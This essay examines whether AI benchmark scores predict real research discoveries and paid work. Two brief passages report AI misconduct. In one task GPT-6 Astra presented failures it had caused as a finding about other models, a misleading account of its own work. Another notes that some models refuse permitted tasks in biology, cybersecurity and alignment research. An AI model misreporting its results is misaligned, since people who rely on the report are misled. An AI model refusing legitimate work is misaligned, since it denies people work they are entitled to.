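
The scores gave no basis for forecasting the October and November results. GPT-6 Astra's 98 per cent on Tier 4 corresponds to one mistake on the 41 private problems. A model that could also settle the exponent of matrix multiplication could have solved only one more problem on the test.

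The same scores were much too high as estimates of success rates on research problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three of the models also have Tier 4 scores.

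| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Open Erdős conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3% |

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The model's Tier 4 score greatly overstated how often it could solve an important open problem, but nobody could have inferred from that score that the model would help to settle a famous one. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on whether we want to know the model's usual result or its best one.

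### Flaws in real software

ExploitBench, the security test that GPT-6 Astra saturated, has a maximum score, but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws real software contains. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush counted the flaws that several software makers had disclosed. The table scales the partial 2026 figures to a full year so that the rates are comparable.

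| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Counted until | Annual rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times | 18 to 27 |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

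These counts combine the work of many people and models, and they end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot be matched with one model's test score. The link to AI is clear for OpenSSL and fairly clear for cURL. Only 1.3 per cent of the Microsoft disclosures credit AI, although people may use AI without mentioning it. Anthropic's account of its model Mythos Preview, which METR quotes, gives more direct evidence. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. In their prompt, Anthropic's researchers did little more than ask the model to find a vulnerability.

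A count of flaws is itself a proxy for danger. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. METR also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that 45 per cent more flaws were disclosed in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had used rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the number of exploited flaws may later show a similar rise.

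### Budgets and repeated attempts

Tests also limit how much computation a model can use on a problem. FrontierMath stops each attempt at a million tokens. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a release of several hundred results in October 2026, puts the average result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

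The budget can change a model's score on the 68 Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, during the official run, but the researchers did not count the result because the attempt cost $405. It had gone over budget because they had metered spending at another model's lower prices. The Lean requirement can be a larger obstacle. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model that repeated the discovery from scratch could easily have run out of money before finishing the formal version.

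The number of attempts matters even more. A test usually scores one attempt, or the average of a few, but a discovery needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then after n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The model is equally capable in each case, but someone who saw only its average score on the problem would expect it to fail.

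This works only if someone can easily recognise the successful attempt. Lean can check a proof, and a researcher can test whether a suspected security flaw is real. The participants in the British medical study had no such check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, and its examples include finding vulnerabilities.

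Repeated attempts also don't help with a problem that is beyond the model. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29 per cent after one run to 39 per cent after four and 46 per cent after 32, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. If each attempt had had a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of a thousand failures would have been below 1 in 20,000. Claude Fable 5 later solved 87 per cent of the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, which GPT-5 probably could not have done with more attempts.

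Developers can also spread their attempts over many problems. With a 1 per cent chance on each of 300 problems, a model should solve about three, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which three. Sometimes a model can solve a problem but nobody has asked it to. After OpenAI announced that its Astra model had constructed a "non-sofic group", an algebraic object that mathematicians had long sought, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove that such groups exist. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by Mowshowitz, takes this as a sign that existing models could already prove more than anyone had asked of them. The later users had the advantage of knowing that the groups existed and that a model could find the proof.

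### Failures that nobody announces

If discoveries come from large numbers of attempts, a list of discoveries is weak evidence of how often models succeed. Willison (2026) raised this problem when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on 1 August. The company said each had cost under $2,000, but did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator, and quote the mathematician Terence Tao making the same complaint.

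OpenAI disclosed with its October release how many open problems its model had tried. According to Leech and colleagues, the total was about 4,000, and the release covered 372 of them, or 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as complete solutions, or roughly 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The 6 per cent success rate is far below OpenAI's FrontierMath scores, but the model still produced more than 200 complete solutions.

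A list of problems fixed in advance is a stricter test, because nobody can drop the failures afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's official score on the 68 Erdős conjectures was two. The researchers then made further attempts, often with larger budgets, and raised the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single run could easily have missed them.

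For 56 of the remaining conjectures, all 172 attempts failed. These failures don't rule out a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance were 1 per cent, all 172 would still fail about 18 per cent of the time. At $300 each, 300 attempts on one conjecture would cost $90,000, which a leading AI company could afford for a famous problem.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of them came from OpenAI's October release, which used a newer internal model. Bloom had picked the conjectures for their difficulty, and a quarter were solved within about two months. Selective reporting cannot explain this, because Bloom chose the list before the solutions appeared. But it does hide the effort involved, as nobody knows how many outside attempts failed on the other 51.

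Epoch AI built an earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly to provide what *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator" for AI's contributions. By the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems, in four grades from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem. A program can check any proposed solution, so most problems ask for a concrete object, such as a matrix with certain properties. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was in the lowest grade.

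The set is less useful for estimating a success rate. Epoch AI thinks 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and it doesn't publish percentage scores for models. It has also removed problems it later judged too minor or impossible to check reliably. In June 2026 it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website.

METR's August study avoids the objection differently, by counting all public discoveries in a field, whoever made them, so a company cannot raise the total by keeping quiet about its failures. METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws and a probable one in mathematics, where the evidence was weaker. AI had settled three problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. Submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server had roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of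 papers, like a count of lines of code, measures only activity. Heavy spending by companies and their customers on the search for security flaws may also explain part of the increase in flaws found.

METR saw no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept improving at about its usual rate, and only one change to it was credited to a language model. METR found this puzzling, given the many reports of AI improving algorithms, and suggested that companies might be keeping their best methods secret. One of the seven series tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication. Two months later OpenAI broke the record for that exponent by the largest margin in decades, so the past rate of discovery predicted the result no better than the test scores did.

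Earlier attempts to find elliptic curves of high rank are unusually well documented. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which x and y are fractions, apart from a finite number. The highest known rank was 28 from 2006 and 29 from 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple, although both knew the field well.

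By November, people using AI had found three curves of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, one of them, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others had examined roughly 10^19 curves. A record like this can depend on the size of the search, and a test that allowed only a few attempts would have missed it. The number of curves examined is not a language model's failure rate, because ordinary programs can check trillions of curves.

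All of the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, though Li has found new surfaces to apply it to. Epoch AI had included the rank-30 problem in its open set hoping that an AI would solve it through what *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* calls "a useful new idea". Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected the August records to be the first sign of an unpublished method for reaching any rank, and that a new record would follow every week. New records did not come at that pace, and he sees no sign that anyone has such a method.

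## Samples of paid work as application benchmarks

A test of paid work has to measure how often a customer would accept what a model produces, because someone who pays for a report or a floor plan needs that particular piece of work to be usable. A mathematician, by contrast, can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that works.

Computer buyers can avoid most of the problems with SPEC's suites and sampled runs by timing the programs they use. Similarly, an organisation can give a model some of its own work and grade the result as it would an employee's. Epoch AI did this twice in late 2026. Two broader tests, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are more like SPEC's suites, because their designers collected real work from many people and standardised it.

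### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October, Hong and colleagues gave six leading models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The researchers graded the output with rubrics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 per cent.

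The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style, but it put so much information into one chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

Hong tested newer models in November and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. No model met the full standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

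The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) barely showed this 17-point gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI of 174 for Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. A month earlier the mismatch was smaller and in the other direction, with GPT-6 Astra leading Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index but tying with it on the work tasks. If Epoch AI's tasks are the better guide, the index gave the wrong size for the gap between the models in both months. But there are so few tasks that one very good or very bad attempt can move a model's average by several points.

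### Why 65 per cent of a rubric is not 65 per cent of a job

A rubric gives partial credit, but a manager usually has to accept a piece of work or send it back. The criteria also differ in difficulty, so a model that meets the easier 65 per cent may have done much less than 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues, for example, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

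The share of criteria met can also be a poor guide to the share of finished work a manager would accept. Suppose a report is acceptable only if it meets all ten criteria, and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On this assumption, the 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 means a tenfold difference in the amount of acceptable work. In practice a model's failures tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so the chance of a perfect result is probably higher than the table shows. Even so, a model's rubric score could rise for years with little effect on how much of its work people accept, and then a few more points could make most of it acceptable.

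Partial credit also scores mistakes separately, even though one mistake can invalidate all the work that depends on it. For one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much text each model could generate) so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A rubric could still give it marks for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, but anyone who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

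A result that fails the standard may still save time as a draft. But before using it, someone has to find the mistakes, which means checking the correct parts too.

Removing the charting task, which Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first attempt, lowered Epoch AI's average. If the researchers had kept it as a twelfth task, scored it at 100 per cent and weighted all tasks equally, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 68 per cent instead of 65. More importantly, one task in twelve would have met the standard instead of none in eleven. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always make models look incapable of the whole job, however much of the original job they have taken over.

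### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) samples work from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, for a total of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that the professional delivered.

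The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, which took people an average of 404 minutes each. Experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. They used no rubric and gave no partial credit. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model did at least as well as the professional, so about 50 per cent means rough parity.

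Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 later passed 50 per cent, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. In February 2026, Epoch AI judged in *How close is AI to taking my job* that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. On this measure, the best models had matched experienced professionals by early 2026.

Equalling a professional half the time does not halve the cost of the work, because someone has to find out which half is good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task whenever the result is not good enough:

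expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × time without AI

Here w is the model's win rate. Checking took 109 minutes on average. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the expected time is about 360 minutes instead of 404.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
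| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

Ranking the four models by raw speed reverses their order by how much time they save an expert. GPT-4o produces documents fastest, but an expert who used it would take longer than one who worked alone. By the same formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if its win rate is above about 28 per cent. Even if every document were good enough, the work would go only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each one.

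The formula understates the models' usefulness in some ways. An expert can repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and gets quicker at checking with practice. The formula also leaves out the review that people's own work often needs. But it favors the models by ignoring the harm from serious mistakes that the expert misses.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that they bought most of the projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. Each comes with the client's brief, any files needed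 and the version the freelancer delivered.

The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They therefore asked evaluators for a single overall judgement of whether the AI's version satisfied the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each project, and the majority decided.

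In the first tests, an agent called Manus did best, with six of its 240 projects (2.5 per cent) accepted. Much of the rejected work had obvious faults. About 18 per cent of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36 per cent were incomplete, such as an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. Some of the rise probably came from better test conditions rather than better models. The spending limit was originally $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but by July it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had more professional software and a critic that reviewed their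 drafts.

A score by number of projects completed can differ from a score by their value. In the first tests, Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Manus's six projects made up 2.5 per cent of all projects but 1.2 per cent of the total value.

### Different samples of work

GPT-5 took part in the first round of both tests:

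| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Well-paid, mostly digital occupations | Freelance projects |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

A stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index does not explain this difference. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing entries on GDPval, they judged only about 29 per cent to be bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and some better than it. If that sample is typical, roughly four-fifths of GPT-5's GDPval work was usable. Judging GDPval by usability would therefore widen the gap.

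Project length is not a convincing explanation either. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed increased, and it concluded that METR's time-horizon method does not suit this kind of work. Models can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

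The main difference seems to be the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, audio and architecture projects, which require an agent to use specialist software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. The few early successes on the index included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks, but also audio editing and image generation. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval shows how much AI could help workers with tasks common to many professions, whereas their test measures whether AI can complete a whole project alone.

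The benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields rather than the whole economy. It includes chip design, cybersecurity, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis chose this narrow range because it expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields in which the most capable models are worth their price. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent. We can infer little from this low score about how much work in these fields models can do, because the designers wanted tasks difficult enough to distinguish between future models.

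GDPx and Epoch AI's tasks also rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 per cent, whereas Fable 5.2 had a large lead on Epoch AI's tasks. Both tests consist of realistic professional work, so a realistic test may still rank models wrongly for a particular buyer. A company designing chips might reasonably prefer GDPx, and a small research institute might prefer Epoch AI's results.

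The scoring rules for GDPx also affect the results. Nearly every model scored zero in law and finance at launch, because those tasks normally give no partial credit. Some models also refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment research, or have safety filters that block them, and GDPx counts these as failures. That is right for a customer who needs the work done, but it understates what the models can do. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that drops biology, cybersecurity and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they accept that either ranking could be called correct.

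### What samples of work leave out

Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as why a client disliked the last report. GDPval largely removes the need for such knowledge by putting the full context in the request, so its scores overstate how well models would do ordinary office work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect by cutting the requests to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index has a similar bias because its designers asked the freelancers for clarifications and missing materials before finalising the projects. Epoch AI's tests have less of this bias because the models had to gather more of the context themselves.

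The ban on clarifying questions makes the scores too low. A freelancer can ask what the client wants and revise the work after the client has seen it. The models in these tests could do neither, and METR's maintainers similarly judged each patch without letting the model respond to comments. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that mostly involve dealing with people, such as tutoring and project management. If models are worse at those jobs than at the ones it includes, the exclusion makes its score too high as an estimate for all remote work.

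Every headline score leaves out the time needed to check the model's work, and so overstates the model's value to its user. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed only 11.4 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the model's work with the freelancer's finished version. A client has no such version, and would probably take longer or miss more faults.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower the models' scores. GDPval favours the models by choosing self-contained computer work and leaving out tasks that depend on proprietary software or talking to colleagues. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end software development because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Models are good at programming, so this exclusion probably lowers their scores. Epoch AI's removal of the charting task and SemiAnalysis's preference for difficult problems also lower the scores.

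Graders make mistakes too, and random mistakes tend to pull scores towards the middle. If a model's work is almost always unacceptable, most grading errors will be undeserved acceptances, which raise its score, and the opposite happens if its work is almost always good. On GDPval, two human experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so grading errors probably shrink the differences between models. Some bias may also remain despite the blind comparison, because the experts could sometimes guess the author from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

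The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but when nearly all the work is bad, people will agree on most of it even if they cannot recognise the good projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers did audit every success before calculating how much money AI could save, which catches undeserved acceptances but not undeserved rejections.

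Automated graders have a clearer bias. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although it had been accurate on the older models used to calibrate it. In one project, a client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To discover this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI graders are still poor at using. As AI work comes to look more professional, more of its faults will be hidden in this way, and human graders may also start to miss them.

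### Why high scores have had little economic effect

Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had matched experts on GDPval while their economic effects remained muted. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that models still fall short of the standard paid work requires. In their own tests, even the best output needed a person to find and correct the mistakes. They expect much larger economic effects as models reach the full standard on more tasks. As a small example, Epoch AI partly automated the charting step in its daily work once a model could do the charting task from these tests.

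The other explanation is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They therefore regard statistics on adoption and growth as lagging indicators, and tests such as GDPval as a way to anticipate economic effects. On this view, a high test score and a small measured economic effect can both be accurate.

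The first explanation fits Epoch AI's own experience better. Its staff know the models well and were trying to hand work over to them, so slow adoption probably doesn't explain why people still did the remaining tasks. For the same reasons, Epoch AI's experience is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a bank would change its procedures after a model had met the standard.

The time and money spent on checking and on failed attempts can also keep the effect small, even when firms adopt a model immediately. At GPT-5's win rate on GDPval, a firm that adopted the model at once and used it sensibly would have done those tasks only 12 per cent faster. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded on about one project in six, and a client cannot know in advance which one. If every attempt used the full $150 budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in attempts, more than the $633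 that freelancers charged on average. The true cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most attempts would not use all of it. Even so, a client would have had to inspect about five failures for each success.

If quality has been the obstacle, companies should hand tasks over to models soon after the models can do them reliably and cheaply, as Epoch AI did with its charts. If adoption is slow, many companies will go on paying people to do those tasks for years. Finding out which explanation is right would require following particular tasks inside many companies, but all four of these tests end once a grader has judged the work.

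## What allows a proxy to predict performance in use

Anyone who expects AI proxies to fail because IPC does is relying on an argument like this:

1. IPC omits factors that affect running time, and that is why it misleads.
2. AI proxies also omit factors that affect performance in use.
3. Therefore AI proxies mislead in the same way as IPC.

Instructions per cycle (IPC) does mislead as a measure of performance. But running time exactly equals the instruction count divided by the product of IPC and clock rate, so an engineer who knows the instruction counts and clock rates can calculate the error and correct it.

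AI proxies also omit factors that affect performance in use. Operation counts omit memory bandwidth, pretraining loss omits post-training, and exam scores omit what the user does with the answer. But these omissions do not necessarily make the proxies misleading. IPC ranks two systems wrongly only if the omitted factors favour the system with the lower IPC by more than the gap in IPC. When both systems run the same binary at the same clock rate, comparing their IPC introduces no error. An AI proxy can likewise rank models correctly if the omitted factors vary little among them, or if models with higher scores are usually better in the omitted respects too.

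Nobody can calculate in advance whether a given AI test will predict performance in use. Chip ratings come closest to IPC, since fairly simple formulas relate arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to the speed of generating text. No formula relates a medical exam score to patients' health, or a software test score to hours saved. People who use such scores rely on the fact that models with higher scores have usually been more useful. This correlation can be strong, but unlike the identity for running time, it may not hold for next year's models or for a different group of users.

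### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the ECI combines benchmark results into a single score. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so a plain average would favour models tested on the easier ones.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the index avoids this. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

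expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
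| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but gives little information about much stronger or weaker ones.

A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. It doesn't use a model's release date or the amount of compute that went into it. A model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes provide little information. The program produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90 per cent interval.

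C is the number that best accounts for a model's scores, and the procedure for estimating it uses no measure of useful work. The method assumes that one number is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say that this assumption is not literally true and that they chose it for simplicity. Their capability estimates still accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is evidence that the index predicts another test, but not that it predicts performance in use.

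### One common factor and its critics

The more closely benchmarks agree, the better a single number can work. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

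Researchers also look for a common factor, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for little more than a twelfth of the variation. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 per cent for twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for ten benchmarks and 156 models. The equivalent figure for tests of mental ability in people is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

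The most serious objection is that this factor may not be an ability. Larger and newer models do better on almost everything, so a factor could appear even if the skills had nothing else in common. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor among open models is largely a proxy for their size. His statistical model, which separates size from capability, predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than earlier methods did. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

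Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu instead used release dates, which accounted for about half the variation in the common factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no fall. In both studies the benchmarks remained correlated after the adjustment, so the objection seems partly right, in that much but not all of the agreement among benchmarks reflects general progress.

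Krakauer (2026) objects in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the factor is breaking up. On four older benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. But the last group contained only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant factor.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, smaller pattern that Epoch AI found in its own data. Models that score highly on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI uses this pattern to ask why a common factor exists. Its "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability improves performance on every task. Its "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want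 them all.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but which one is right matters for predicting performance in use. If the deep explanation is right, a model with higher scores should also be better at jobs that nobody has tested, whereas under the contingent one the scores are a good guide only to the kinds of work that developers have concentrated on. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also produce exceptional results in mathematics. Epoch AI later found no acceleration on WeirdML, whose conditions developers had not trained for, and this also fits the contingent explanation.

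### Strong correlations over time, weak ones among current models

A test that correlates closely with usefulness over several years can be almost no help in choosing among the models on sale today. In this invented example, the last column shows the share of a company's jobs that each model completes acceptably.

| Model (invented) | Year | Test score | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 5% |
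| B | 2024 | 40 | 20% |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 35% |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 52% |
| E | 2026 | 82 | 46% |
| F | 2026 | 84 | 50% |
| G | 2026 | 86 | 48% |

Across all seven models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Among the four models from 2026, it is −0.40. A company that chose G for its test score would get the third-best of these four, and D, which has the lowest score, would do the most work.

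Factors that the test omits move the 2026 models' results up or down by a few percentage points. That hardly matters when test scores range from 20 to 86, but it determines the models' order when scores range from 80 to 86. Nearly everything about AI models has improved since 2023, so almost any two measures will correlate over that period, as Epoch AI warns about its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

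In the summer of 2026, four leading models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) had ECI scores within 1.5 points of one another. Epoch AI's figures show the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about five weeks of progress. Each model's 90 per cent interval was about 6 points wide. All four are clearly more capable than GPT-4, which scored 126, but the index cannot establish which of them is best. Models that tie on the index can also perform differently at work, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's own tasks.

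The best evidence that general scores predict results on tests of paid work comes from Zhu. The study used models' average scores on eleven benchmarks to predict their scores on four others that test economically useful tasks, including GDPval. The average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. However, release timing and scale alone accounted for 46 per cent, so a good part of that predictive power came from differences between newer and older models. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

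Predicted scores can also be too imprecise to rank similar models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's results on five benchmarks to predict its results on the rest, with a median error of 3.9 points. This would save a developer a lot of testing, but an error of that size can easily reverse the order of two models that are really 2 points apart. The paper notes that the order of nearly tied models is fragile.

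### When the order survives and the level does not

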